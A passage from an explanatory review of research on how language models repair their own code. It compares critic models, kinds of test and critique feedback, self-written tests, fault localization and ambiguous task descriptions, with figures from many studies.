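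The study favoured easy tasks to save the participants' time. Fourteen of the 20 were introductory, compared with only a fifth of the APPS test set. This probably didn't exaggerate people's advantage over GPT-4. Weighting the three difficulty levels by their share of the test set gives success rates of about 21% with GPT-4's explanations and 43% with people's, a slightly larger gap than the original. But 60% of the weight then falls on three interview-level tasks, so the recalculated figures are rough.

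### Critic swaps on newer models

*A-ProS* (Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the first experiment with newer models. It used GPT-4 and GPT-5 as repairers and paired each with three critics in turn: DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for long reasoning; Llama 3.3, a general-purpose model; and Codestral, a model specialised in code. The tasks were 167 problems from the finals of ICPC, an international university programming contest, and 200 easier ones from Codeforces, a contest website. Each failed program got up to three rounds of criticism and repair.

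Tabassum and colleagues report how many problems each pairing had solved by the end, including those the repairer solved at its first attempt, without the critic. The table instead shows the share of initially failed problems that each pairing later solved, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Critic | GPT-4 on ICPC | GPT-5 on ICPC | GPT-4 on Codeforces | GPT-5 on Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
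| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.1% | 39.8% | 18.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 15.0% | 21.2% |
| Codestral | 10.5% | 35.9% | 13.2% | 19.6% |

The critics rank in the same order in all four columns, which supports the idea that some critics are better regardless of the repairer, but the best and worst differ by only 4 to 6 percentage points. On Codeforces, none of the differences between critics' final totals was statistically significant. On the harder ICPC problems, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 as the repairer made a difference of about 25 points, much more than the choice among these critics did. On Codeforces, the same change made a difference of 6 to 8 points.

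This result limits the bottleneck claim less than it might seem. The experiment did not test GPT-4 or GPT-5 explaining its own failures or working without a critic, so it cannot show what an outside critic added. GPT-5 was also probably better at programming than any of its three critics, whereas the original experiment always paired a repairer with a stronger model.

A small test with a sharper contrast between good and bad explanations gave a larger effect. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies real bugs in distributed systems, which are large programs that run across many machines. Six of the bugs had both a good diagnosis, which identified all the code responsible, and a bad one, which identified none of it. The researchers gave a repairing model the good diagnosis, the bad one or none, and kept everything else the same.

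The model edited the responsible code in 9 of 18 attempts with a good diagnosis, 2 of 18 with no diagnosis, and none of 18 with a bad one. The good diagnosis also cut the average cost of an attempt from $2.02 to $1.34.

Jiang and colleagues checked where the model had edited the code, not whether the program then worked, so these figures are not repair success rates. The measure also favours good diagnoses almost by definition, because they name the code the model has to edit to score. The informative result is that the model edited the right place only half the time after being told where it was. People wrote the faulty code in these systems, so the test concerns repair in general rather than a model's repair of its own mistakes.

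Two studies of web-page code also suggest that better feedback improves repair, but they measure the quality of the pages rather than whether programs pass tests. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trains a page-writing model and a critic together, then pairs versions of the two from different stages of training. For every version of the page-writing model, keeping that model fixed and switching to a later critic led to better revisions.

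In *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026), a critic's feedback raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter model's web pages by 17.8%. Asking the model to refine its pages without feedback raised it by 1.5%. The 17.8% figure uses the best page from several rounds, so part of the difference may come from having more versions to choose from.

Nobody appears to have repeated the human study with a model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest later work is *ELABORATION* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of cooperation between people and models on contest problems. Most of its feedback comes from a model, OpenAI's o1-mini, which plays either a student who relies on its own knowledge or a teacher who can consult correct solutions. The teacher's feedback is therefore similar to a reference-informed critique. On problems published after GPT-4o's training data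 ended, GPT-4o solved 38.7% alone, 42.0% with the student's feedback and 48.8% with the teacher's.

Better-informed feedback helped more, as we would expect if feedback quality is the bottleneck. But the feedback in this benchmark also covers understanding the problem and planning a solution, so part of the gain may come from help given before any program has failed. The benchmark also includes sessions with real people on 300 problems. Yang, Liu and colleagues report that people and models tend to spot different bugs, which would help explain why participants in the 2023 study, who saw GPT-4's explanations, could do better than either alone.

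In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, "human feedback" was the least effective of the four kinds of feedback with GPT-4o. However, no person wrote that feedback, so this result does not count as a replication either.

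## How much does each kind of feedback help?

Swapping the critic shows that some explanations help more than others, but many repair loops have no critic, only test output. To compare kinds of feedback, researchers have given the same repairers a pass/fail signal, an error message or a critique and counted the successful repairs.

### Early results with test output

Chen and colleagues' self-debugging study, which first appeared in 2023, compared four kinds of feedback. The first was a pass/fail signal, and the second added the failing test and the program's actual output. In the third, the model also explained its code line by line before repairing it. In the fourth, it instead wrote a trace, a step-by-step account of what the code would do on the failing input. The model wrote the trace without running the code, so the trace could contain mistakes.

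One set of tasks was to translate 560 C++ functions into Python, and the other was MBPP. The table shows the share of tasks solved after up to ten rounds of repair. Most of the successful repairs took three rounds or fewer.

| Feedback | Codex, translation | GPT-4, translation | Codex, MBPP | GPT-4, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 80.4% | 77.3% | 61.4% | 72.8% |
| No repair, one fresh sample | 84.5% | 80.0% | 65.4% | 77.0% |
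| Pass/fail signal | 89.3% | 80.9% | 68.2% | 78.8% |
| Test output | 91.6% | 88.8% | 69.4% | 80.6% |
| Test output and explanation | 92.5% | 90.4% | 69.8% | 80.4% |
| Test output and trace | 87.9% | 89.5% | 70.8% | 80.2% |

On MBPP, the pass/fail signal raised GPT-4's score by 6 points, and test output added another 1.8. Explanations and traces did not raise it further.

Test output helped most with GPT-4's translations, perhaps because it can reveal errors caused by differences between C++ and Python. In one example from the paper, a translated function returned 1.8 instead of 1. Anyone who knows both languages can guess the fault from that number, because dividing one whole number by another drops the fractional part in C++, while Python's ordinary division keeps it. Over 30% of the successful translation repairs involved differences between the languages.

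The explanations in this study describe what the code does, so they are not strictly critiques. Chen and colleagues also had the model write messages about its errors, but in preliminary tests these gave no benefit beyond the line-by-line explanations.

Repair had up to ten rounds, so the row with one fresh sample is not an equal-budget comparison. Even so, one fresh sample took GPT-3.5 to 72.6% on MBPP, compared with 70.8% for repair with a pass/fail signal and 72.2% for repair with test output. The fresh sample had an advantage because all three tests determined whether the model needed it, while the repair loop used only one.

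Much of the benefit depended on running the code. When the models judged their own programs without running tests, GPT-4's translation score rose by at most about one point. Codex's MBPP score fell from 61.4% to 57.6% with the simplest feedback, which means that it broke more programs than it fixed.

### Six kinds of feedback on the same programs

In the self-debugging study, each model repaired its own failures, so different models faced different faults. FeedbackEval instead gives every model the same faulty programs. In the February 2026 revision, Dai and colleagues use 572 programs: 164 from HumanEval, 230 from CoderEval (whose tasks come from real open-source projects), and 178 from SWE-bench Verified, each limited to one function.

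The repairers were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GLM-4-Plus and Qwen2.5-72B, all from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. Each model had one attempt at each program with each kind of feedback, and Dai and colleagues ran the whole experiment twice. The table gives repair success rates averaged over the five models. The last column weights the three benchmarks equally.

| Feedback | HumanEval | CoderEval | SWE-bench Verified | Average |
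|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique without the solution | 72.1% | 30.9% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| Static-analysis messages | 81.4% | 31.2% | 34.9% | 49.2% |
| Pass/fail signal | 79.6% | 36.1% | 43.5% | 53.1% |
| Test results | 85.9% | 40.4% | 47.6% | 57.9% |
| Reference-informed critique | 89.0% | 41.1% | 58.4% | 62.9% |
| Mixture | 90.7% | 43.7% | 56.4% | 63.6% |

The pass/fail signal is a strong baseline here, since repairers fixed more than half of the programs after learning only that something was wrong. This may be partly because Dai and colleagues created many of the faults by making small changes to working programs, and a capable model can find those changes by reading the code.

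Static-analysis messages did worse than the pass/fail signal on average, and much worse on SWE-bench Verified. Reports of unused arguments or poor style can send the repairer to the wrong part of the code.

Test results raised the average by 4.8 points over the pass/fail signal, about half the gain from the reference-informed critique. The gap between the two was smaller for the strongest repairer. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 66.9% of programs with test results and 68.7% with the reference-informed critique, compared with 52.9% and 59.8% for Qwen2.5. A stronger repairer apparently needs less help to find the cause of a failure. But on SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-R1 still scored 7 points higher with the reference-informed critique than with test results.

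Adding the other kinds of feedback to the reference-informed critique improved the average by only 0.7 points and lowered the result on SWE-bench Verified by 2. Dai and colleagues suggest that long, varied feedback may dilute the important part.

A second experiment allowed three rounds, with new feedback of the same kind after each failure. On SWE-bench Verified, the second round added between 2.6 and 6.6 percentage points, depending on the feedback, and the third between 0.6 and 2.7. With test results as feedback, the average rose from 50.3% after one round to 55.2% after two and 56.8% after three. Dai and colleagues conclude that the gains level off after two or three rounds. But the experiment stopped at three, and some slowing is inevitable because the remaining programs are the hardest.

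### Why a critique did worse than no explanation

In FeedbackEval, repairers scored 48.8% when given critiques written without the solution. All five did better with no explanation at all, by margins ranging from 2.9 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 5.1 for GPT-4o.

The tie between the two kinds of feedback on SWE-bench Verified is probably an accident. The first round of the three-round experiment repeated the same conditions, and the averages on that benchmark were 39.5% with the critique and 44.8% with the pass/fail signal. GPT-4o's result with the critique was 41.6% in one experiment and 31.0% in the other, so small differences in that column mean little.

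GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was weaker at programming than most of the repairers it advised, wrote the critiques. The prompt that Dai and colleagues printed in 2025 gave it the code, its description and the surrounding project code, but included no test output and did not mention that the program had failed. It asked for potential issues and suggestions for improvement in at most three sentences. The revised paper also describes these critiques as based on the model's own inferences.

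The critic therefore had no information that the repairer lacked. Its advice could help only if it analyzed the code better than the repairer did, which a weaker model seldom does.

In one example from the paper, a program that checks cryptographic signatures crashed because it passed too many arguments to a function. The test results included a traceback, Python's record of where a crash happened, and the repairer used it to remove the extra argument. The unaided critique discussed how the program imported its keys and whether its hash functions were compatible. Given that critique, the repairer added exception handling and left the extra argument in place.

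This is good evidence that a weak critic without test results can do harm. It is much weaker evidence about a strong critic shown the failing test, which is the setup Olausson and colleagues used.

Giving the critic, GPT-4o-mini, a correct solution raised the average from 48.8% to 62.9%. The critic was no more capable, and the repairers and faulty programs were unchanged, so most of the gain came from the information available to the critic. The 14-point gain is also direct evidence that the repairers could have fixed many more programs if the critic had diagnosed their faults correctly.

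### Tests and critiques over ten rounds

In *CONVCODEWORLD*, Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025) let models repair their own programs and combined test output with critiques. They used the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench and allowed up to ten rounds of feedback.

The feedback combined one of three levels of test output (none, the first three tests, or all tests) with one of three levels of critique (none, beginner-style, or reference-informed), making nine combinations. Every combination also included any compiler errors. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of critique. The beginner-style critique mostly restated the compiler or test output in ordinary language, sometimes with a guess at the cause.

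The table gives the share of tasks that two models from 2023 had solved by the end. DeepSeek-Coder is an open model with 6.7 billion parameters.

| Repairer | Critique | No test output | First three tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 46.0% | 60.3% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4 | Beginner's | 46.0% | 61.9% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4 | Reference-informed | 89.7% | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | None | 35.2% | 37.7% | 37.5% |
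| DeepSeek-Coder | Beginner's | 35.2% | 43.3% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Reference-informed | 82.8% | 82.5% | 83.1% |

When compiler errors were the only feedback, without test output or a reference-informed critique, both models scored the same as they did with a single program and no feedback. ConvCodeWorld has no condition that gives only a pass/fail signal, so part of the gain in the test columns may come simply from learning that the program is wrong.

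The two models differ most in how much test output helps them. All the tests together raised GPT-4's score by 24.5 points and DeepSeek-Coder's by 2.3, so the gap between them grew from 10.8 points to 33. The reference-informed critique, without any tests, raised both scores by more than 40 points and reduced the gap to 6.9.

DeepSeek-Coder could evidently write the corrected code for many tasks once it had a description of what to change, but it could almost never work out that description from a failing test. GPT-4 could do so for a good share of the tasks, though far from all. The weaker model's main limitation was diagnosis, as the bottleneck claim predicts, so a loop that supplies only test output can understate how much such a model can repair.

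The beginner's critique fits the same explanation. With all the tests available, it added 10.7 points for DeepSeek-Coder and 2 for GPT-4. GPT-4o, which wrote the critique, solved 50.8% of the tasks on its first attempt, which made it only slightly stronger than GPT-4 but much stronger than DeepSeek-Coder. In FeedbackEval, the critic was weaker than most of the repairers, and its critiques did harm. A critique seems to help when its author knows or notices something that the repairer would miss.

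Raw test output is full of file names and line numbers, and some of DeepSeek-Coder's gain may simply come from a plain sentence about the failure being easier for a small model to use. Extra material can hurt a weaker model's performance. Qwen1.5-32B solved 75.9% of the tasks with the reference-informed critique alone, but only 57.1% when all the test output was added. The 72-billion-parameter model in the same family improved from 84.4% to 87.2% with the same addition.

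Training a model to reason at length appears to improve its use of test output. Han and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 70B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The ordinary model solved 67.7% of the tasks with all the tests and 84.6% with only the reference-informed critique. The reasoning version solved 72.7% and 82.0%, so the critique's advantage was about 9 points instead of 17.

### Does the critic give away the solution?

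The largest gains on both benchmarks come from critics who have seen a correct solution. Some of those gains may come from the critics passing on the solution rather than diagnosing the fault.

Han and colleagues checked for this in two ways, first by searching the critiques for signs of copying. The critic's prompt labelled the solution "ground truth code", so a critique containing that phrase showed that the critic had been given the solution. GPT-4o used the phrase in 2.5% of its critiques, GPT-4 Turbo in 31.4% and GPT-4 in 51.1%, which is one reason the researchers chose GPT-4o as the critic. Only 0.1% of GPT-4o's critiques included corrected code.

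Repairers also received the solution itself. After one round, GPT-4 solved 70.0% of the tasks with the critique and 97.9% with the solution. For GPT-4o, the figures were 68.5% and 79.7%. The critiques therefore did not contain everything in the solution.

Han and colleagues' checks are too weak to support their conclusion that exposure to the correct code does not explain the improvement. The first, a search for one phrase and for pasted code, will miss a solution described in ordinary words, and the second rules out only a complete copy.

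The worked example in the critic's prompt shows how easily this can happen. A function should sort a list in ascending order but sorts it in descending order. The example critique correctly identifies the fault, a single comparison sign, but then recommends Python's built-in `sorted()` function, which is the entire reference solution. A critique with that recommendation would pass the phrase search, and a repairer could follow it without understanding the fault.

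Another result suggests that access to the solution mattered more than skill at debugging. GPT-4's success rate after one round stayed between 62.9% and 67.1% whether the reference-informed critic was GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. GPT-4o did slightly better with critiques from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, than with its own, at 65.8% against 64.2%. We might expect larger differences between critics if the critiques depended mainly on finding faults in code.

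A reference-informed critique is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how much an expert's explanation could help, because real experts usually have no solution to compare with. Two raters also judged only 25% of the simulated critiques to be like an expert's, compared with 30% of real users' messages to a chatbot, although they found the critiques helpful more often. The human-explanation study is better evidence that a diagnosis can help without a solution, because its participants had none.

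Neither benchmark compares repair with fresh samples at an equal budget. In ConvCodeWorld, a model with feedback could write eleven programs, while GPT-4's 46.0% comes from one. Ten more attempts without feedback would probably have produced some of the rise to 70.5%. Han and colleagues could not have tested this at their settings, because they used a temperature of zero, at which fresh samples would be nearly identical. In FeedbackEval, a model could have ignored the faulty program and written the function from scratch, and the results do not show how often that would have worked.

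This omission doesn't affect the ranking of the kinds of feedback, since each had the same number of attempts.

### Which errors do messages help to fix?

How informative an error message is depends partly on the programming language. Python usually starts running a program even if it contains a mistake, whereas Rust's strict compiler rejects many faulty programs before they run and gives a detailed error message for each rejection.

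*PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) measured the effect of feedback on six models, using 1,651 contest problems and five languages. Two of the models were commercial, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and four were open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. After a failure, each model received up to two rounds of feedback.

| Language | Change in pass@1 | Change in share of results that were compilation failures |
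|---|---|---|
| Rust | +6 points | −8 points |
| C++ | +5 points | −5 points |
| C | +5 points | −4 points |
| Java | +4 points | −1 point |
| Python | +4 points | 0 |

Rust gained the most, and it started with the most compilation failures. Before feedback, 42% of the results from Qwen2.5 14B in Rust were compilation failures, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. Getting a program to compile did not always make it correct. As compilation failures in Rust fell by 8 percentage points, the share of test runs with wrong output rose by 3.

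Nogueira and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difficulty of the errors, since a missing import is easier to fix than a flawed algorithm. That is plausible, but the models also received more detailed feedback on compilation errors. A model whose program failed to compile or crashed received the full error message. If the program ran but gave the wrong answer, the model was told only that the program had failed the tests and reminded to print nothing but the output. It never saw the failing input or the expected result. PROBE therefore shows that models can use compiler messages, but not how many wrong answers they could have fixed with equally detailed feedback.

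PROBE's figures also allow a rough comparison between repair and fresh samples, though the paper doesn't make it. Averaged over the six models, drawing five samples instead of one raised the share of problems solved by about 10 percentage points. Each additional sample helps less than the one before, so the first two of the four extra samples must have contributed at least half of that gain, or about 5 points. Allowing up to two repairs of a single program also raised the share by about 5 points. On average, then, repair with feedback may have helped no more than drawing two more samples.

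In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) showed models the failing input with the actual and expected output. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, and two non-reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini, on the 32 LeetCode problems that the four had failed most often. The models got ten attempts at each problem, in Python and in Java.

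The reasoning models kept solving more problems in later rounds, while the other two models often stopped improving after one or two rounds. The next table combines the counts for both languages. An error counts as fixed if the next program passed more tests, even if it still failed some, so the table does not show repair success rates.

| Error | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 163 of 292 fixed (56%) | 244 of 892 fixed (27%) |
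| Time limit exceeded | 25 of 111 fixed (23%) | 21 of 119 fixed (18%) |

After a wrong answer, the reasoning models made progress about twice as often as the weaker models given the same kind of message. The true difference may be smaller, because a model stuck on a problem adds a failure to its total every round. The hardest problems therefore lower the weaker models' figures the most.

Compilation errors were rare but easy to fix. The models fixed 15 of 17, all of which were in Java. They fixed runtime errors less consistently, with 24 of 29 fixed in Python but only 4 of 17 in Java. Most of the Java failures came from GPT-4.1-mini, which fixed none of its ten.

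Reasoning gave much less of an advantage when a program was too slow. Such programs often need a different algorithm, which is a larger change than correcting an output. The feedback was also poorer. It was only an instruction to optimise the time complexity, and it didn't identify the slow part or the input that had exposed it. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1's first Java program passed 99.56% of the tests and then ran out of time, because a loop repeated work at every step through a tree. The model rewrote the program nine times, receiving the same instruction after each failure, but all ten versions exceeded the time limit.

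## Why do models misdiagnose their own code, and what does a wrong diagnosis do?

A critic has to detect that a program is wrong, find the fault and say how to fix it. In the Sunday program, the fault is the modulo operator, which should be removed. Reliable tests can detect the failure, but without them the critic has to do that too. The task description gives only one example, SAT, for which the faulty program correctly prints 1, so running it would not expose the error.

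### Finding a mistake and correcting one

The best-known evidence that models can correct errors they cannot find comes from reasoning in words rather than code. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to simple puzzles, all written by Google's PaLM 2 model, and marked the first wrong step in each. In one solution, the model is sorting four words alphabetically and leaves one out at the fourth step. People did the marking for four of the five kinds of puzzle, and they agreed almost perfectly without any special expertise. When asked to find the first wrong step, GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, was right for only 52.9% of the solutions.

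Tyen and colleagues then told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was and had it rewrite that step and continue from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the kind of puzzle, while restarting from a random step corrected 5% to 22%. Using the true location made success 1.7 to 3.5 times as likely, which is good evidence that location matters. But "can correct them" is a generous summary, since more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every kind of puzzle.

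These models are now old, but models still had this difficulty in 2025. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate the error in a wrong solution to a maths problem even when they could see a correct one. This is compatible with FeedbackEval, where seeing a correct solution made a harmful critic useful, because a critic that has seen the solution can describe what the code should do without finding where the faulty version goes wrong.

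### When the model writes its own tests

Programmers often ask for code before any tests exist. A model can then write its own tests, but it has to work out the expected output from the task description, with no correct program to check it against. Suppose a model overlooks "tomorrow or later" and writes a test that expects 0 for SUN. The faulty Sunday program passes this test, but a correct program fails it, and a repairer following the error message would change the correct program's 7 to a 0.

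The first of these outcomes could be called a false pass, and the second is a false alarm. Both occurred in *Reflexion* (2023), which had GPT-4 write up to six tests and run its program on them. If the program failed, GPT-4 wrote itself a note about what went wrong and tried again. This raised the share of problems solved from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval but lowered it from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP.

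The paper attributes the weaker result to false passes. Of the MBPP programs that passed GPT-4's own tests, 16.3% were wrong, against 1.4% on HumanEval. This explains why the loop gained little on MBPP, but it can't explain a loss, because a wrong program that slips through would have been wrong without the loop too. To end up below its starting point, a loop has to break programs that were correct, and that takes false alarms. The paper's own figures show plenty of them: 59% of the MBPP programs that failed GPT-4's tests were in fact correct. (Some of the three-point drop may also be ordinary variation between runs.)

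Running no tests at all was no better. On 50 hard Rust problems, GPT-4 solved 60% when it wrote one program per problem and 52% when it reflected on its code without running tests. The difference is only four problems, but it fits the other results for loops without an oracle.

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on four models from 2024. Each model wrote ten tests per problem and had two rounds of repair. The table shows the share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests for grading. "Details" means the input, the expected output and the program's output or exception.

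| Model | First program | Benchmark's tests, with details | Own tests, pass/fail signal | Own tests, with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 69.5% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 79.3% | 75.6% |

Every model improved when it used the benchmark's tests and got worse when it used its own. Detailed feedback from its own tests made the decline larger. After a false alarm without details, a model can still conclude that its program was correct, but if the feedback includes a wrong expected output, the model can try to match it.

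Most of the individual tests were right. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, 89.8% of the expected outputs were correct. But one bad test is enough to fail a correct program, and all the expected outputs were correct for only 59% of the problems. (If mistakes fell at random, ten tests would all be right just 34% of the time. They evidently cluster, perhaps on problems whose description the model has misread.)

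Bad tests can give a strong model more false alarms than true ones. About 88% of GPT-4o's first programs were correct. If 41% of those met at least one bad test, false alarms affected about 36% of all problems. Only 12% of the programs were wrong, so even if the tests caught all of them, about three in four alarms would be false. This rough estimate is probably too high because it assumes that bad tests are equally common on problems the model gets right and on those it gets wrong, but Chen and colleagues did find more false alarms than true ones on both HumanEval and MBPP.

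Models write more incorrect programs on harder problems, so a failed test is more likely to indicate a real error. GPT-4o solved 46.0% of the LiveCodeBench problems on its first attempt and 49.1% after two rounds of repair using a pass/fail signal from its own tests. None of the other three models improved, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 55.8% to 49.3% when it received detailed test feedback.

One remedy is to drop the model's expected outputs, which may be wrong, and give it an accurate record of the program's run instead. In another version of the loop, software ran the program on the model's test inputs and recorded the value of each variable along the way, and the model judged from this record whether anything looked wrong. All four models then made small gains on LiveCodeBench, of 0.5 to 1.6 points after two rounds, but results on the easier benchmarks were mixed.

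Tests written by people can miss faults too. In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, Jha (2026) collected 488 failing programs from three open models of 26 to 32 billion parameters. Of these, 212 passed every test normally visible to a repair loop and failed only hidden tests. A loop that starts repairs only after a visible test fails would have left all 212 unrepaired.

### Knowing where, but not why

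Once a test has failed, there are ways of looking for the faulty line without asking a model. Jha used a standard one, which scores a line highly if failing tests run it and passing tests mostly don't:

> score = n_f / √(N_f × (n_f + n_p))

Here N_f is the number of failing tests, and n_f and n_p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line. The Sunday program has seven possible inputs. When all seven are used as tests, one fails and six pass, and every line runs in all of them. Every line therefore scores 1/√7, or about 0.38, so the scores don't help locate the bug. Such ties were common in Jha's programs. With the tests a loop would normally see, the method picked out a usable stretch of code in only 44 of the 488. A much larger set of tests raised that to 177.

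For those 177 programs, Jha removed the suspicious lines and had the model fill the gap. As a control, the model also filled a gap of the same length at a random place in the program. The repair worked in 4.3% of attempts at the suspicious place and 1.1% at the random one. The difference was not statistically significant for any single model, so it is only suggestive. The low success rate at both places is more striking. In 48.9% of attempts, the model wrote back exactly the lines that had been removed. Tyen and colleagues found that PaLM 2 also often repeated its faulty step, so they had to let it try up to eight times to produce a different one. Telling a model only where its mistake is may not correct the misunderstanding that caused it.

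Newer models seem to need the bug's location less. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (October 2026) tested coding agents, which are models that can search a codebase, run commands and edit files over many steps. The agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and tried to repair real bugs in open-source projects. Giving them the locations predicted by recent fault-finding methods lowered the repair success rate in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 4.45 percentage points, and raised it by 0.40 points in the other.

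Correct locations still cut the tokens spent on a repair by up to 39.2%, but a description of the bug's cause could raise the success rate beyond what the location alone achieved. Shi and colleagues studied bugs in existing projects rather than a model's own mistakes, so their finding doesn't directly update the 2023 result. But it suggests that when an agent can search for itself, the information it most lacks is the cause of the bug.

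### A wrong diagnosis, step by step

The vote-counting program mentioned earlier is a good example of a critique that finds the place and misses the reason. If nobody wins the election, the program must print "Runoff!". The description says that a candidate wins with "a simple or absolute majority", and explains in brackets that this means more votes than any other candidate. GPT-4's program first collects everyone who is tied for the most votes in a list called `winner`, then applies this condition:

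`if len(winner) == 1 and max_votes > total_votes // 2:`

The first half checks that there is a single leader, which is all the task requires. The second half also requires the leader to have more than 50% of the votes. Python's `//` operator divides and rounds down, so with the 11 votes in the failing test, the leader needs more than 5. Connie Froggatt has 4 and nobody else has more than 2, so the program prints "Runoff!" where the test expects her name.

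Olausson and colleagues count GPT-4's advice to also accept exactly half among its plainly inaccurate critiques. Following this advice means changing `>` to `>=`. The program then checks whether 4 is at least 5, which is false, so it still prints "Runoff!"

This wrong advice doesn't damage the program. It even helps in some elections, since a sole leader with exactly 5 votes out of 11 should win and now does. But it uses up a critique and a program from the budget, and the next round begins with the same error message. The invented critique of the Sunday program was worse, because following it broke answers that had been right.

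The critique pointed at the right comparison, and deleting it along with the `and` would have fixed the program. But the critic accepted the program's mistaken definition of a majority and looked for a smaller mistake within it. Putting the numbers from the failing test into the proposed condition would have exposed the error immediately, but neither the critic nor the repairer was told to do this.

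### Does a model share its critic's blind spots?

GPT-4 may have missed the real fault because it had written the program. A model might be less critical of text that it takes to be its own, or it might lack the knowledge needed to spot the mistake, whoever made it.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) looks at the first possibility by placing the same errors either in a model's own answer or in text from outside. Models often corrected an error in outside text but missed the same error in their own answer. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, according to *Cross-Context Review* (2026). Models corrected themselves more often when their next sentence was started for them with a word such as "But" or "However", so they were able to correct the errors but something failed to trigger that ability.

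*Cross-Context Review* proposes having the model review its work in a new session, where the work seems to come from somebody else, but doesn't measure whether this removes the blind spot. The benchmark's errors were also in areas such as mathematics, and many repair loops already present the failed program in a new message with evidence that it is wrong. The blind spot may therefore matter less in self-repair than the 64.5% figure suggests.

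The July 2026 code-review experiment by Xiang and colleagues bears on the second possibility because GPT-5.5 (run through OpenAI's Codex tool) and Claude Opus 4.7 each reviewed both their own drafts and the other model's. The reviewer saw every draft in a fresh prompt, described as a "submitted solution".

| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
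| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | +15 |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | +21 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | −10 |

GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two thirds of its own mistakes without running anything, which suggests that it can recognize many of them. Opus fixed five more, but it is also the better programmer on these tasks, so its advantage may not come from having different blind spots. On Opus's own ten failures, the outside reviewer did no better than Opus, though ten is too few to settle much.

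Some of the fixes may be new solutions rather than repairs, and the experiment has no fresh samples to compare them with. At least one of Opus's 26 fixes only removed formatting marks that had kept the grading software from reading the program.

The clearer result is that GPT-5.5 sometimes failed to notice that a draft was already correct. It broke about 12% of Opus's correct drafts, in one case by replacing a working solution with a faulty one that used a different data structure. Opus had 106 correct drafts and only 10 wrong ones, so a reviewer that fixes three can break at most three, or 2.8% of the correct drafts, without lowering the total. As with self-written tests, a larger share of the reviewer's objections are false alarms when the writer is better.

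Xiang and colleagues point out that their prompt had no separate step for deciding whether to intervene. They asked the model to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs, which gives a reviewer a reason to rewrite code that works. A more cautious prompt might break fewer programs, but they didn't test one.

GPT-4 misjudged almost half of the puzzle solutions that PaLM 2 wrote. This suggests that using the same model to write and judge a solution explains at most part of such errors.

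### When the task description is the problem

A model can also misunderstand an ambiguous task description and write code that correctly implements its misunderstanding. If the description allows both readings, a critic that compares the code with it will find no contradiction. Only a test's expected output, or the person who set the task, can show which reading was meant. Olausson and colleagues suggest that ambiguity may be one reason the benefit of self-repair is so hard to predict, but they did not test this.

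*From Failing to Passing* (Akli, Akli et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete task descriptions lowered pass@1 by 20–40%. Its method, DualFix, changes the description instead of the failed code. GPT-4o-mini first rewords the description using the error message, and the original model writes a new program from the new text. If that program also fails, GPT-4o-mini goes back to the original description and applies a short list of general rules, such as replacing mathematical symbols with plain English. An automated search developed these rules on other tasks, and they are allowed to clarify the description but not add to it.

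The table shows the share of failed tasks that each approach solved. In the self-repair column, the model saw its failed program and the error message and had one attempt. Rewording by rules alone also allowed one attempt, and DualFix allowed two.

| Model | Tasks | Self-repair | Rules alone | DualFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | LiveCodeBench | 4.6% | 11.9% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | APPS | 2.2% | 8.2% | 11.6% |
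| Codestral 22B | LiveCodeBench | 7.9% | 21.6% | 25.8% |
| Codestral 22B | APPS | 5.9% | 13.8% | 17.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | LiveCodeBench | 27.8% | 36.1% | 44.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | APPS | 20.4% | 27.8% | 30.6% |

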